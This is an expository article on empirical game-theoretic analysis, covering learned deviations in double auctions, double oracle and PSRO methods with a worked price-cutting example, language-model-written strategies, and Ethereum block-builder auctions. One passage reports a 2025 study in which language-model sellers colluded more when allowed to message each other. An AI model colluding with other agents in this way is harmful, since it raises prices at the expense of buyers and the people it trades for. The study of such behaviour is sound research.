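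| Market | Average arrivals per trader | Equilibrium profit | Trained trader's profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 106 | 114 | 8% |
| B | 10 | 152 | 170 | 12% |
| C | 24 | 1,259 | 1,402 | 11% |

Market C has the same length, arrival rate and variation in values as the 2018 market, yet the gain is 11% instead of about 1%. The better learner may not explain the whole difference, because zero-intelligence traders also earned almost three times as much in market C as in the 2018 market, so the two markets clearly differ in other ways. One known difference is that market C has 25 traders instead of 17.

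The baseline may also have been weaker, because Mascioli and colleagues took their equilibrium settings from earlier studies and don't report whether a different zero-intelligence rule would have done better in the new simulator. Wright and Wellman had criticised earlier work for comparing new strategies with a single, untuned zero-intelligence rule. If the old settings no longer fit, a fixed rule could have achieved part of the 11%. Running the ten rules from 2018 against the same 24 traders would show how much.

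In another experiment in market C, two traders could choose between the zero-intelligence strategy and trained networks. In equilibrium, neither used the zero-intelligence strategy. The other 23 traders couldn't choose, so the result doesn't show what would happen if every trader could.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) applied the test to a different game, in which two traders each sell off a holding over several periods and try to keep trading costs low. When pairs of deep-learning agents trained together, their costs were lower than in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then made one player follow the average learned selling schedule whatever happened, and trained the other against it. The learner found a cheaper schedule, so it is not a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow the average one.

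This profitable deviation shows that the recorded schedule is not an equilibrium, but the strategies of the agents that produced it may still be one. Unlike a recorded schedule, a trained agent can react when its rival changes course, and the threat of a reaction might make the deviation unprofitable. The test must therefore keep the other players' complete strategies fixed, including their responses to behaviour that never occurs in equilibrium.

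### When simple traders are good enough

Wright and Wellman concluded that zero-intelligence traders are acceptable in studies of double auctions if the analyst first solves for their equilibrium settings and includes early acceptance. They reasoned that the learner gained less than a trader would lose by choosing one of the worse fixed rules. Their conclusion seems fair for their market, but the results of Mascioli and colleagues suggest that it may not hold in other markets or against a stronger learner.

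Whether a gain of 1% or 10% matters depends on the question. Analysts often use these models to compare equilibria in two versions of a market, such as one with a market maker and one without. The comparison may still be right if adapting would change behaviour by a similar amount in both. If the gain from adapting is much larger in one version, a comparison based on simple traders could make the wrong design look better, so it makes sense to run the learned-deviation test in both.

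Low regret is weaker support for a prediction about behaviour, such as how far from their true values traders will quote. To test such a prediction, the analyst should also add plausible missing features one at a time and solve the game again. Wright and Wellman did the reverse, removing early acceptance and solving again. Adding features this way takes more simulation than testing a single deviator, because the other traders must be able to respond.

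### Language-model traders

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 put large language models into double auctions, but they mostly measure how the market performs or which traders do well, rather than how much one trader could gain by switching strategies.

*FinEvo* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the widest range of traders, with 20 types that include fixed rules, forecasting networks, reinforcement learners and language models. Types that do well gain a larger share of the population. Language-model traders came to dominate after a negative news shock, but two forecasting networks prevailed in a simulation of one trading day in July 2025. This agrees with the older finding that the winner depends on the competition. The model's "innovation" term only moves shares among the 20 existing types, so the model can't reveal a profitable strategy that nobody included.

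Two other studies found that sellers gained an advantage. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that language-model sellers colluded more when they could message each other. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) simulates repeated auctions in which households trade electricity. Sellers pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, and their share of the profit was still growing when the simulation ended.

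High prices alone don't show that sellers are coordinating. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) found in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* that markets of language models often failed to reach the competitive price even without signs of collusion. They repeated a classic 1962 laboratory experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom knew only their own limit price. If the market works perfectly, six trades take place at about $2.00. Each market contained copies of a single model and ran for five rounds, and they repeated every experiment ten times.

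Traders using GPT-5.4 averaged only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. They kept improving their quotes by one cent and rarely accepted a standing offer until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed, by which time the round was often over. They realised 36% to 67% of the possible gains from trade. Traders using the smaller GPT-5.4 mini realised 79% in the first round, rising to 91% in the last. Buyers using this model accepted offers when the gap was still about $0.25.

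Struski and colleagues identify this willingness to accept a standing offer as the difference between working and stalled markets. It resembles the feature Wright and Wellman removed. But it can't be the full explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers across an even wider gap, about $0.50, and its markets realised only 58% to 83% of the gains.

A GPT-5.4 trader that accepted offers earlier than the rest might have earned much more, since most of its rivals finished each round without trading. Struski and colleagues did not test this, but they have released their code, so another researcher could replace one of the 22 traders with a rule that accepts any offer yielding at least half its target profit, and compare its earnings with the model's in the same position.

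## Generating new strategies automatically

When a learned strategy beats an equilibrium, as happened in the double auctions, the analyst can add it to the set and solve the game again. Repeating this many times builds the strategy set as well as testing it, so the analyst no longer has to guess in advance which strategies matter. But the analyst does have to decide what each new strategy should learn to beat, and that decision can change the predicted price.

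### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate the profiles of the current strategy set and fill in the payoff table.
2. Choose a response target, which gives each player a mixed strategy over the current set.
3. For each player in turn, hold the others to the target and search the underlying game for the strategy that earns the most.
4. Add the new strategies, simulate the profiles that contain them, and return to step 2. Stop when the search finds no gain or the budget runs out.

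This procedure is called the double oracle method when the target is always a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game. An oracle is any routine that returns a best response, and the original 2003 version had one for each of two players. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the more general form, in which the analyst can choose other targets and usually finds the responses by deep reinforcement learning. In PSRO papers, the rule for choosing a target is called a "meta-strategy solver" because "meta-strategy" there means a mixed strategy over policies.

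Each round requires a training run for each player and simulations of the new strategy profiles. If two players have 49 strategies each and both add one, there are 99 new profiles. With three players there are 7,351, or fewer if some players are interchangeable.

### Cutting prices from 10 to 2

Suppose two firms with no costs each choose a whole-number price from 1 to 10. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, and if the prices are equal, each firm sells half a unit. A firm that charges p therefore earns p if the other firm's price is higher, p/2 if it is the same, and nothing if it is lower.

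The analyst starts with a set that contains only the price 10, so each firm earns 5. The best response is 9, which earns 9. After the analyst adds it, the only equilibrium is for both firms to charge 9, and the best response to that is 8. In general, when both firms charge p, each earns p/2 and could earn p − 1 by undercutting, so the regret is

(p − 1) − p/2 = p/2 − 1

This is positive for every price above 2.

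| Prices added | Predicted price | Profit per firm | Profit from undercutting | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Double oracle stops at a price of 2, which is an equilibrium of the underlying game. An analyst who could add only three strategies would predict a price of 7. If the firms could set prices in cents, the prediction after three additions would be 9.97, and double oracle would need 998 additions before it stopped.

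If the target is instead a uniform mixture, in which the rival is equally likely to charge any price in the set, the first three additions are again 9, 8 and 7. Against a rival that picks at random from 10, 9, 8 and 7, a price of 6 always wins the sale and earns 6. A price of 7 earns 7 in three cases out of four and 3.5 in the other, an average of 6.125. The best response is 7, which is already in the set, so the set and the target stop changing. But if both firms charge 7, either could raise its profit from 3.5 to 6 by cutting its price to 6.

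The process stalls because the target puts too little weight on the lowest price. Call that price k and its probability in the target w. Charging k earns k(1 − w) + kw/2, while charging k − 1 earns k − 1 for certain, so undercutting is better only if

w > 2/k

At a price of 7, w would have to be above 0.286, but the uniform mixture sets it to only 0.25. An equilibrium target sets w to 1, so the response keeps undercutting until the price reaches 2. A target halfway between the equilibrium and the uniform mixture lowers the price further than the uniform mixture does, but undercutting stops at 3.

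Researchers often equate the uniform target with fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which players respond to the average of all their rivals' past plays. Wellman and colleagues explain that the two match if each round's response counts as a play. In the price game, counting repeats changes the outcome. If the second 7 counts, the rival charges 7 with probability 0.4, and the best response becomes 6. Fictitious play eventually reaches 2, but takes more than 80 rounds instead of eight, because each price must be played often enough relative to all the higher ones before another cut is profitable.

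### When an equilibrium is a poor target

In the price game, responding to the equilibrium is at least as fast as responding to any other target, because a firm that is already the cheapest gains nothing by cutting its price further. In other games, responding to the equilibrium can produce a long series of small improvements that a different target would avoid.

Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, constructed an extreme case with 1,000 strategies per player. Starting from strategy 1, double oracle adds strategy 2, then strategy 3, and continues through a long chain until it reaches strategy 1,000, where both players earn 100. It adds strategy 3 after strategy 2 because strategy 3 earns 0.200 against strategy 2, while strategy 1,000 earns 0.199. If each player instead looks for the best response to an even mixture of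 strategies 1 and 2, strategy 1,000 earns 0.102 and strategy 3 earns 0.100, so strategy 1,000 is added next.

They chose these payoffs to make the point, but the problem, overfitting, also arises in practice. A best response to an equilibrium only has to do well against the strategies used in that equilibrium, and it may do badly against others. Wang and Wellman cite a 2009 study in which double oracle approached equilibrium so slowly that even adding random strategies could have sped it up considerably.

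Regularised targets reduce overfitting by keeping some probability on other strategies. Projected replicator dynamics, one of the original PSRO targets, gives every strategy in the set a small minimum probability. Wang and Wellman's alternative, regularised replicator dynamics, runs ordinary replicator dynamics from the uniform mixture but stops once regret within the empirical game falls to a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the target from close to uniform towards an equilibrium.

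They tested this mainly on Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two rounds of betting. In the two-player version, they tried thresholds of up to 0.6 on the sum of the two players' regrets. Every threshold they plotted gave a lower final regret than double oracle, and 0.35 did best. The new target also led to faster progress than fictitious play and double oracle in four board games and in a computer-security game with 125 preselected strategies.

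One experiment in three-player Leduc poker combined the method with a search that starts from the newest strategies and simulates older ones only as needed to check an equilibrium. By the time each player had 50 strategies, the search had simulated 112,290 of the 125,000 profiles, about 10% fewer than simulating them all.

The advantage over double oracle doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning, since it held across the thresholds Wang and Wellman plotted. The evidence is weaker for markets, because they tested a two-player bargaining game but not an auction or a market with many traders. In the bargaining game, the new target led to outcomes with a higher total payoff.

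Their explanation is that regularised targets have lower regret in the underlying game than the empirical game's own equilibrium does. In the price game, even a poor target can have lower regret than the equilibrium. With 10, 9, 8 and 7 in the set, the uniform mixture has a regret of 2.19, while the equilibrium, in which both firms charge 7, has a regret of 2.5. The uniform mixture is still the worse target because only the equilibrium leads to a new price.

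Wang and Wellman also tried responding to the minimum-regret constrained profile, which is the profile in the set with the lowest regret in the underlying game. In a simple poker game, this was slightly faster than double oracle from three of four starting points, but it could be slower in other games. Adding a strategy may barely change this profile, so the next response is often similar to the last. A good target needs to be reasonably stable but change enough to produce new strategies.

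A language model can also design the rule for choosing targets. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrite the rule's code and kept versions that worked well on four training games. They compared the resulting rule with five standard ones, including Nash and uniform, on those games and 14 others. It ranked in the top three on all 18.

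Li and colleagues then removed parts of the code to see which mattered. Some of the model's additions slightly hurt performance on the games it hadn't trained on. The researchers also wrote a much simpler version, which typically left about 13% less regret on those games than the evolved code. They used exact best responses throughout and offer no proof that either version converges.

### Comparing exploration methods fairly

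The language model in that study designed one rule for choosing targets and another for picking the final profile from the finished strategy set, so the comparison measured both rules together. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022) show in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that such a comparison can be misleading if the aim is to learn which method finds better strategies.

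They give an example with three strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Starting from the same strategy, double oracle and fictitious play both add the same second strategy, so they have identical sets. But if the analyst scores double oracle by the equilibrium of its set and fictitious play by its uniform mixture, the regrets are 2 and 1.5. In the next round, fictitious play repeats a response, and its regret falls to about 1.37 even though no new strategy has been added.

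Analysts can avoid this by using the same rule to pick a profile from every method's strategy set. Wang and colleagues recommend whichever available rule finds profiles with the lowest regret in the underlying game. When they used one rule for every method in Leduc poker, projected replicator dynamics was only slightly better than double oracle, and only in later rounds. Scoring each method by its own rule had made the gap look much larger.

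Measuring regret in the underlying game requires finding a best response, which often takes too much computation in a market simulator. A common substitute is to pool the strategies from all the runs and measure each method's regret against the pool. Each method is then tested against the same alternatives, including strategies that only one method found.

But regret against the pool is only a lower bound on true regret. In the price game, if double oracle and the uniform target each get three additions, both runs find the same four prices. Charging 7 then has zero regret against the pool, although its true regret is 2.5. Regret against the pool can also rank methods incorrectly. In a poker test where Wang and colleagues could calculate true regret, fictitious play had lower regret than double oracle against the pooled strategies but higher true regret.

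The pool is therefore most useful for catching failures, because a large gain measured against it is real, apart from sampling error. To make a ranking more reliable, the analyst can use the same learning algorithm and budget to train new responses to each method's final profile, then add them to the pool.

### Genetic search in an auction

The search for a response can also use methods other than reinforcement learning. *A Novel Method for Automatic Strategy Acquisition in N-player Non-zero-sum Games* (Phelps, Marcinkiewicz and Parsons, 2006) used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best existing ones. Wellman and colleagues describe this as the first use of automated strategy generation in the field. The paper studied a double auction with 12 traders, which collects everyone's offers and then carries out all trades at a single price.

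They started with three strategies. One bids its true value, one learns by trial and error how much profit to demand, and the third is GD, the predecessor of the GDX program from the double auction contests. In the replicator dynamics, 94% of random starting mixtures led to everyone using GD.

Phelps and colleagues then checked how sensitive this prediction was to the payoffs. When they raised the trial-and-error learner's payoffs by 5% and lowered the other strategies' payoffs by 2.5%, 61% of starting mixtures led to everyone using the learner. This suggested that a modest improvement to the learner could change the outcome, so they searched for a better version.

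Fifty binary digits described each candidate strategy, setting its learning algorithm, the number of profit margins it could choose from, and other details. The genetic algorithm favoured candidates that would attract the largest share of traders from random starting mixtures, rather than looking for the best response to the equilibrium. The search ran for 32 generations of 100 candidates and took about 1,800 hours of processor time.

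Adding the winning strategy overturned the prediction. Now 97% of starting mixtures led to a population in which about two-thirds of traders used the new strategy and the rest bid their true value. The other 3% still led to GD.

However, the new strategy may have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator. Phelps and colleagues suspected that their method of drawing traders' values left too little variation between neighbouring traders on the supply and demand curves, which would let a trader near the market price shift it with a small markup. They hadn't confirmed this, but early signs suggested that the strategy's success depended heavily on the range of values. Automated search favours any strategy that earns money in the simulator, even by exploiting the simulator's flaws, so the analyst should test each important new strategy under slightly different settings before drawing conclusions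 about the market.

### From neural networks to written code

Deep reinforcement learning can search a much larger space than 50 binary digits can describe. But training may require millions of simulated games or more, and it produces a network whose reasoning is hard to inspect. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the learning algorithm in PSRO with a language model that writes each new strategy as a program.

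In each round, the model receives the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current equilibrium or a summary of their behavior, then writes a program to beat them. Hennes and colleagues compared three versions of this step. In the simplest, the model gets one attempt. In the second, it can revise a losing program up to ten times after seeing the score. The third, which uses the most compute, is an evolutionary search in which the model keeps modifying the most successful programs.

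They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran the loop for 20 rounds. The table shows how the final equilibrium mixtures did in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker against a near-optimal strategy, one that always calls, and one that folds whenever it can.

| Source of the new strategies | Average winnings | Loss to the toughest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with evolutionary search | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Language model with revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
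| Language model, single attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The near-optimal strategy averaged 39.8 because it isn't specifically designed to exploit weak opponents. The language model's programs were often written to exploit them by estimating how likely an opponent was to fold and betting accordingly.

Hennes and colleagues also tested the method in 1,000-round rock-paper-scissors matches against 43 programs written for past competitions. When the language model had no information about the current opponents, its programs won by 135 points on average, but their worst loss was by 614. When the model was given the opponents' code and could revise its programs, they won by 160 points on average and their worst loss was by 38.

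Showing the model the five most heavily weighted opponent strategies also generally worked better than showing it only those above a minimum probability. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest strategy, so the minimum could leave the model with only one opponent. Regularised targets address the same overfitting problem.

These results show that a language model can supply useful responses in two small games, both probably described in its training data. The method hasn't had a comparable test in a market, where an analyst would have to change the rule for when to revise a program. Hennes and colleagues ask for a revision when a program loses on average, which makes sense in a game where equilibrium play breaks even. A trading program can make a profit and still earn less than the equilibrium strategy, so the analyst should compare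 its profit with the equilibrium payoff.

Readable code could be especially useful in market studies. If the winning strategy in the 2006 auction had been a commented program written for that market, the researchers could have looked directly for the lines that exploited how the simulator drew values.

### Keeping the order of moves

A payoff table treats each strategy as a single choice, even if it's a program that reacts to hundreds of events. A tree-structured empirical game keeps some information about the order in which players move and what they know at each point. The analyst can then choose a target that also makes sense in situations that equilibrium play never reaches.

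For example, suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and makes one final offer to a seller who has no costs. In one Nash equilibrium, the seller accepts only offers of 90 or more and the buyer offers 90. But the seller would do better to accept an offer of 60 than to make no sale. A subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring equilibrium play in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that the players never reach. A new buyer trained against the original seller will learn to respond to a threat that a sensible seller wouldn't carry out.

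In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) used subgame perfect equilibrium as the target in a tree-structured version of PSRO. The algorithm converged faster with this target than with ordinary Nash equilibrium in a set of games that included alternating-offer bargaining.

Many market games also have hidden information, so it matters what players believe. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies both a strategy for each player and a belief, which is a probability for each history that the player can't tell apart from the true one. At every decision point, the player's strategy must be at least as good as any alternative σ′, given those beliefs:

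Σ μ(h) U(σ, h) ≥ Σ μ(h) U(σ′, h)

Here h is a possible history, μ(h) is the probability the player assigns to h being the true history, and U is the player's expected payoff from that point on if the other players keep to their strategies.

The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Suppose half of all buyers place a high value on a good, and a seller receives a low opening offer. If every low-value buyer and a fifth of high-value buyers open with such an offer, the seller should set the probability that this buyer has a high value at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one in six.

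Bayes' rule doesn't determine what a player should believe after an offer that no buyer was supposed to make. The definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium used in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) therefore adds a consistency condition. It must be possible to rank all histories by plausibility so that players take only actions that keep a history as plausible as it was, and believe only in the most plausible histories that fit what they have seen.

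Konicki and colleagues adapted a standard poker-solving algorithm to find such equilibria in two-player games. They prove that it converges when one player's gain is the other's loss. For general-sum games, which include most markets, they have only experimental evidence that it performs well, from two types of game. Using these equilibria as targets also produced better empirical games than using ordinary Nash equilibria, although how quickly the games improved depended on how much of the underlying game's information the analyst had left out. The method cannot yet handle an auction with dozens of traders.

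### What the loop guarantees

Double oracle is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in general-sum games, but the guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The underlying game must have a finite number of strategies, the payoffs must be exact, and the analyst must be able to solve every empirical game and find a true best response each time. Each round then either adds a new strategy or shows that no player can gain by deviating from the current equilibrium. Because the number of strategies is finite, the process must end at an equilibrium of the underlying game, though in the worst case it has to add every strategy first.

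Wang and Wellman extend this argument to regularised targets. If each target has a regret of at most λ in the empirical game, the process ends with a set that contains a profile whose regret is at most λ in the underlying game. The prices in that profile may still be far from equilibrium. In the price game, a threshold of 2.4 per firm would accept the uniform mixture in every round, and the process would stop at a price of 7. The final mixture has a regret of 2.19, which is within the threshold, but its average price is 8.5, while the underlying game has no equilibrium price above 2.

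Regret also doesn't have to fall as the strategy set grows. In a four-strategy example from Wellman and colleagues, adding the strategies in a bad order produces regrets of 3, 4 and 5 before the last strategy brings regret to zero. An analyst therefore can't infer from a rise in regret that the method is failing, or from a fall between rounds that it is nearly finished.

The guarantee also doesn't determine which equilibrium the process finds. In the price game, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to charge 1, because a firm that raised its price would sell nothing. Double oracle finds this equilibrium if the analyst starts with a price of 1, but stops at 2 if the analyst starts with 10.

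The analyst can influence the outcome by changing the objective used to generate each new strategy. In *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2024), new bargaining strategies that gave some weight to the other player's payoff led to equilibria with a higher total payoff. In one version, weighting the player's own payoff at 80% and the other's at 20% worked better than weighting them equally. Nguyen, Gu and Wellman, in *Explicit Exploration for High-Welfare Equilibria in Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the same aim by adding strategies that imitate behaviour with a high total payoff.

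These methods are useful for finding equilibria that double oracle would miss. They don't show that real traders would reach the better one.

The assumption of a true best response fails in most market studies. If the learning algorithm always came within δ of the best possible payoff, finding no gain would mean that regret was at most δ, apart from sampling error. But δ is unknown for deep reinforcement learning. If prices in the price game were continuous, a firm could always do slightly better by undercutting its rival by a smaller amount, so there would be no best response to the rival's price.

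Analysts can still make the result easier to judge by reporting the learning budget and the gain found in the last round, and by repeating the process from different starting sets. In the price game, an analyst who stopped after three additions would report that a firm earning 3.5 could gain another 2.5 by undercutting. Readers would then know that the analyst had stopped at a price of 7 while firms still had reason to undercut.

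## Ethereum block auctions: how a different strategy set reversed the prediction

Models of Ethereum's block auctions have produced a reversal similar to the one in the price game, where adding strategies moved the predicted price from 10 to 2. In 2024, Fei Wu, Thomas Thiery, Stefanos Leonardos and Carmine Ventre predicted that evenly matched bidders would in effect collude. By December, the same four predicted that such bidders would compete hard, and they attributed the change to their broader strategy set. They may be right, but the new set doesn't contain the old one, so comparing the two studies can't show whether the added breadth caused the reversal.

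### How builders bid for a block

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its blockchain every 12 seconds. For each block, the network randomly picks one of the computers that maintain the blockchain, called validators, to be the proposer. Choosing and ordering transactions skilfully can earn a lot of money, for example by exploiting a price difference between two exchanges. This takes specialised software, so most proposers sell the right to build the block through an auction system called MEV-Boost.

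Each builder assembles a block and submits it with a bid. Intermediaries called relays check the blocks and show the proposer the bids but not the contents, so the proposer can't copy a block without paying for it. The auction ends when the proposer accepts the highest bid. The winning builder pays its bid and keeps the rest of the block's value.

Part of that value comes from public transactions, which wait in a shared queue that every builder can see. The rest comes from private order flow, transactions that traders and applications send directly to builders they trust. A trader who has found a profitable opportunity doesn't want to reveal it in the public queue, where someone else could take it. Some traders send their transactions to several builders and others to only one.

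Builders can see the highest bid and change their own until the auction closes, but they don't know exactly when it will close. A builder therefore has to decide how much of its private value to bid, when to bid, and whether to react to rivals. The studies differ in which of these decisions builders can make.

### Four rules in two fixed line-ups

*Game-theoretic Model for MEV-boost Auctions (MMA)* (Thiery, 2023) set out the model that all the later work builds on. In this model, transactions arrive at random moments during the auction. Most add little value and a few add a lot. Each builder sees all the public transactions and some of the private ones.

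*Strategic Bidding Wars in On-chain Auctions* turned this into a simulation with four bidding rules. A builder's valuation v is the value of its block minus a fixed profit margin. A naive builder always bids v. An adaptive builder bids

min(v, highest bid so far + δ)

where δ is a small step. Last-minute builders bid v just before the expected close, which is also when bluffing builders replace their fake bids with v.

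The researchers ran 10,000 auctions for each setting, each with four naive builders, four adaptive builders, and either four last-minute or four bluffing builders. When the auction always closed at exactly 12 seconds, last-minute builders won about 7 percentage points more often than naive ones. In runs where adaptive builders needed 50 milliseconds to respond, this advantage disappeared if last-minute builders bid at least 50 milliseconds before the close.

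Uncertainty about the closing time hurt both rules that depend on it. When the close varied randomly around 12 seconds, last-minute builders who aimed for 12 seconds were too late in half of the auctions, and their win rate fell to 18.3%. Bluffing builders won 65.1% of auctions in the same conditions but lost about 0.12 ETH (Ethereum's currency) on average, because they often failed to cancel their bluffs in time.

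Adaptive builders made slightly more per win than the others when no one bluffed. But their win rate fell by about 1.45 percentage points for every extra 10 milliseconds the relay took to process bids, because rivals had often raised their bids by the time an adaptive builder's response arrived. When some builders bluffed, their fake bids forced adaptive builders to offer their full valuation.

These results show that timing and reactions can decide who wins, but not which rules builders would choose. Twelve builders with four rules can form 455 profiles, and the comparison of rules used only two of those profiles. It didn't test what one builder could gain by switching rules.

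### Collusion without an agreement

In *To Compete or to Collude*, Wu, Thiery and colleagues (2024) went further and solved a game. According to their later summary, builders could choose between truthful, adaptive and last-minute bidding. When builders had equal speed and access to order flow, they all chose adaptive bidding. Each builder bid only slightly more than the previous bid, so builders kept large profits and the proposer received a small part of the block's value.

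The researchers call this collusion, although the builders make no agreement. It resembles the two bread shops' promise to match any lower price. A builder that bids high early gains little, because a rival will top the bid.

But adaptive bidding doesn't always keep bids low. If builders have enough time to keep topping each other, the price rises until only one is willing to continue. In the earlier ten-bidder auction, the price would reach the second-highest value, which averages 82, the same as the seller's average revenue in the true sealed-bid equilibrium.

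The bids must therefore stop rising early. In the 2023 simulator, builders act every 10 milliseconds. If they all follow the adaptive rule, the highest bid can rise by at most δ at each step, or about 1,200δ in 12 seconds, and delays reduce this further. If the later game kept this rule, its prediction of collusion may depend on the size of δ as well as on the choice of strategies.

### Bidding a share of private value

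In *From Competition to Centralization*, Wu and colleagues replaced the three rules with meta-strategies. Every builder bids

P(t) + λ × Eᵢ(t)

where P(t) is the value of the public transactions that have arrived by time t, Eᵢ(t) is the value of builder i's private order flow, and λ is the fraction of private value that the builder offers. They assume that builders always offer the full public value, because the proposer could otherwise build a block from the public queue itself. The simulator draws λ from the builder's chosen third once per auction and keeps it fixed until the close.

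Public transactions accounted for nearly 31% of a block's value in their data. The table's last column uses that figure to convert the fractions into shares of the block's total value.

| Meta-strategy | Fraction of private value (λ) | Bid as a share of block value |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0 to 1/3 | 31% to 54% |
| Moderate | 1/3 to 2/3 | 54% to 77% |
| Aggressive | 2/3 to 1 | 77% to 100% |

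Wu and colleagues calibrated the simulator with 75 days of records, from July 11 to September 23, 2024. They used ten builders because the ten largest had built 97.51% of MEV-Boost blocks. A block contained about 105 public transactions, worth about 0.00019 ETH each. Proposers tend to wait slightly longer than expected under the rules, so the auction closes at about 13 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds.

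Private order flow was harder to calibrate because the blockchain records only the winning block. Private transactions made up 10.92% to 36.38% of the transactions in the top ten builders' winning blocks, depending on the builder. The researchers treated the highest figure, from a builder called Titan, as access to all private order flow, and the lowest, which is 30% as large, as 30% access.

This scale is rough. Builders tend to win when they have unusually good order flow, so winning blocks may overstate their normal access. A builder with 100% access in the model also sees everything its rivals see, which rules out the exclusive deals that give some real builders their advantage.

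### Solving the game with α-Rank

Wu and colleagues simulated each profile 1,000 times and solved the game with an algorithm called α-Rank. It imagines a process in which players occasionally try another strategy and tend to keep it if it pays more. The probability of a switch depends on the gain d, which is negative if the new strategy earns less:

ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−Nαd))

N is the size of the population, and α sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice. If d is zero, ρ is 1/N. With N = 10 and αd = 1, ρ is 0.63. For an equally large loss (αd = −1), it is about 0.00008. The algorithm calculates each profile's mass, which is the share of time this process would spend at that profile in the long run.

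If α is large and one profile has all the mass, that profile is an equilibrium of the empirical game, but there may be others. In the earlier two-bidder auction, both the low and middle classes were equilibria. A bidder who switched away from the low class while the other stayed lost 0.9, and one who did the same from the middle class lost 7.0. With a large α, almost all the mass would go to the middle class, and the ranking would not show that the low class was also an equilibrium.

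If the mass is spread over several profiles, the process may be cycling between them. The average use of each strategy may then not be a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, and an analyst would have to calculate its regret to find out.

### Three games

In the equal-builder setting, all ten builders have the same latency, the delay before the relay accepts their bids. In each auction, the simulator draws every builder's access to private order flow from between 30% and 100%. The profile in which all ten bid aggressively has a mass of 1 among the 66 profiles, and each builder wins 10% of auctions on average.

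If all the builders bid conservatively, each would win just as often and earn more. But a builder that raised its bid while the others didn't would win far more often, so Wu and colleagues conclude that this arrangement would collapse. The proposer receives most of the available value. Wu and colleagues measure this by efficiency, the winning bid divided by the value of all public and private transactions in the auction.

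In the simulations with unequal latency, five builders have a latency of 10 milliseconds. The other five start at 10 and become slower in steps of 10, until the gap reaches 200 milliseconds. Each group can divide among the three meta-strategies in 21 ways, so there are 441 combinations for each gap. Both groups still bid aggressively in most cases. Fast builders use the other two meta-strategies slightly more as the gap grows, because slow rivals sometimes miss valuable transactions near the close.

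The difference in win rates reaches about 12%. Proposer revenue and efficiency fall as the gap widens, partly because when a slow builder wins, its block often lacks the latest transactions.

Wu and colleagues conclude that latency alone doesn't centralise the market much. They measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, ten equal builders give an index of 1,000, and the index stays below 1,500 in this game. If the fast group wins 56% of auctions and the slow group 44%, the index is about 1,014.

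However, they calculate the index as if the five builders in each group won equally often, so it couldn't exceed 2,000 even if the fast group won every auction. A market split equally between two builders would score 5,000, so this setup can't show whether latency could let one or two builders dominate.

All builders have the same latency, but five have 30% access to private order flow and the other five have between 40% and 100%. As the gap grows, the builders with more access shift from aggressive to moderate and then conservative bids, but they still win most auctions and earn higher profits. The builders with less access mostly bid aggressively throughout.

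Efficiency first rises because the leading builders can include more private transactions in their blocks. It falls once those builders begin to offer less of their private value, leaving proposers with a smaller share. Wu and colleagues describe this as an oligopoly, a market that a few firms control.

### Five builders with the same order flow

The last result is hard to reconcile with the model as described. If five builders each have access to all private order flow, they see the same transactions at the same time, so their blocks are worth the same. They should then compete fiercely with one another, however weak the other five builders are.

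Suppose the private order flow is worth 100. The next table shows what each of the five stronger builders would earn on average if they all chose the same meta-strategy, and what one of them would earn by moving to the next higher class. It leaves out the five weaker builders, whose bids can reduce these profits but can't make either upward move unprofitable.

| All five choose | Each earns | One that moves up earns |
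|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.4 | 50.0 |
| Moderate | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| Aggressive | 1.1 | – |

If all five builders bid conservatively, one that switches to moderate bidding wins every time and pays half of its private value on average. Switching from moderate to aggressive bidding then more than doubles a builder's profit. Once the others bid aggressively, moderate bids win nothing. In the only equilibrium, all five bid aggressively.

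The simulation may have drawn each builder's private transactions separately, in which case two builders with full access could have blocks of different value. Or α may have been too low. For the larger games, Wu and colleagues used an estimated lower bound for α instead of raising it until the ranking stopped changing. With N = 10 and αd = 0.1, a player switches to the better strategy with probability 0.15 and back to the worse one with probability 0.06, so bad strategies would keep a substantial share. Publishing the payoff table for the game with 100% access would show which explanation is correct, if either is.

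If a single dominant builder has private order flow worth 100 and each rival's is worth 30, it can win by offering slightly more than 30% of its private value. The researchers' explanation of why a strong builder can bid low therefore makes sense for one builder with exclusive order flow, but it doesn't explain why five identical builders would bid low.

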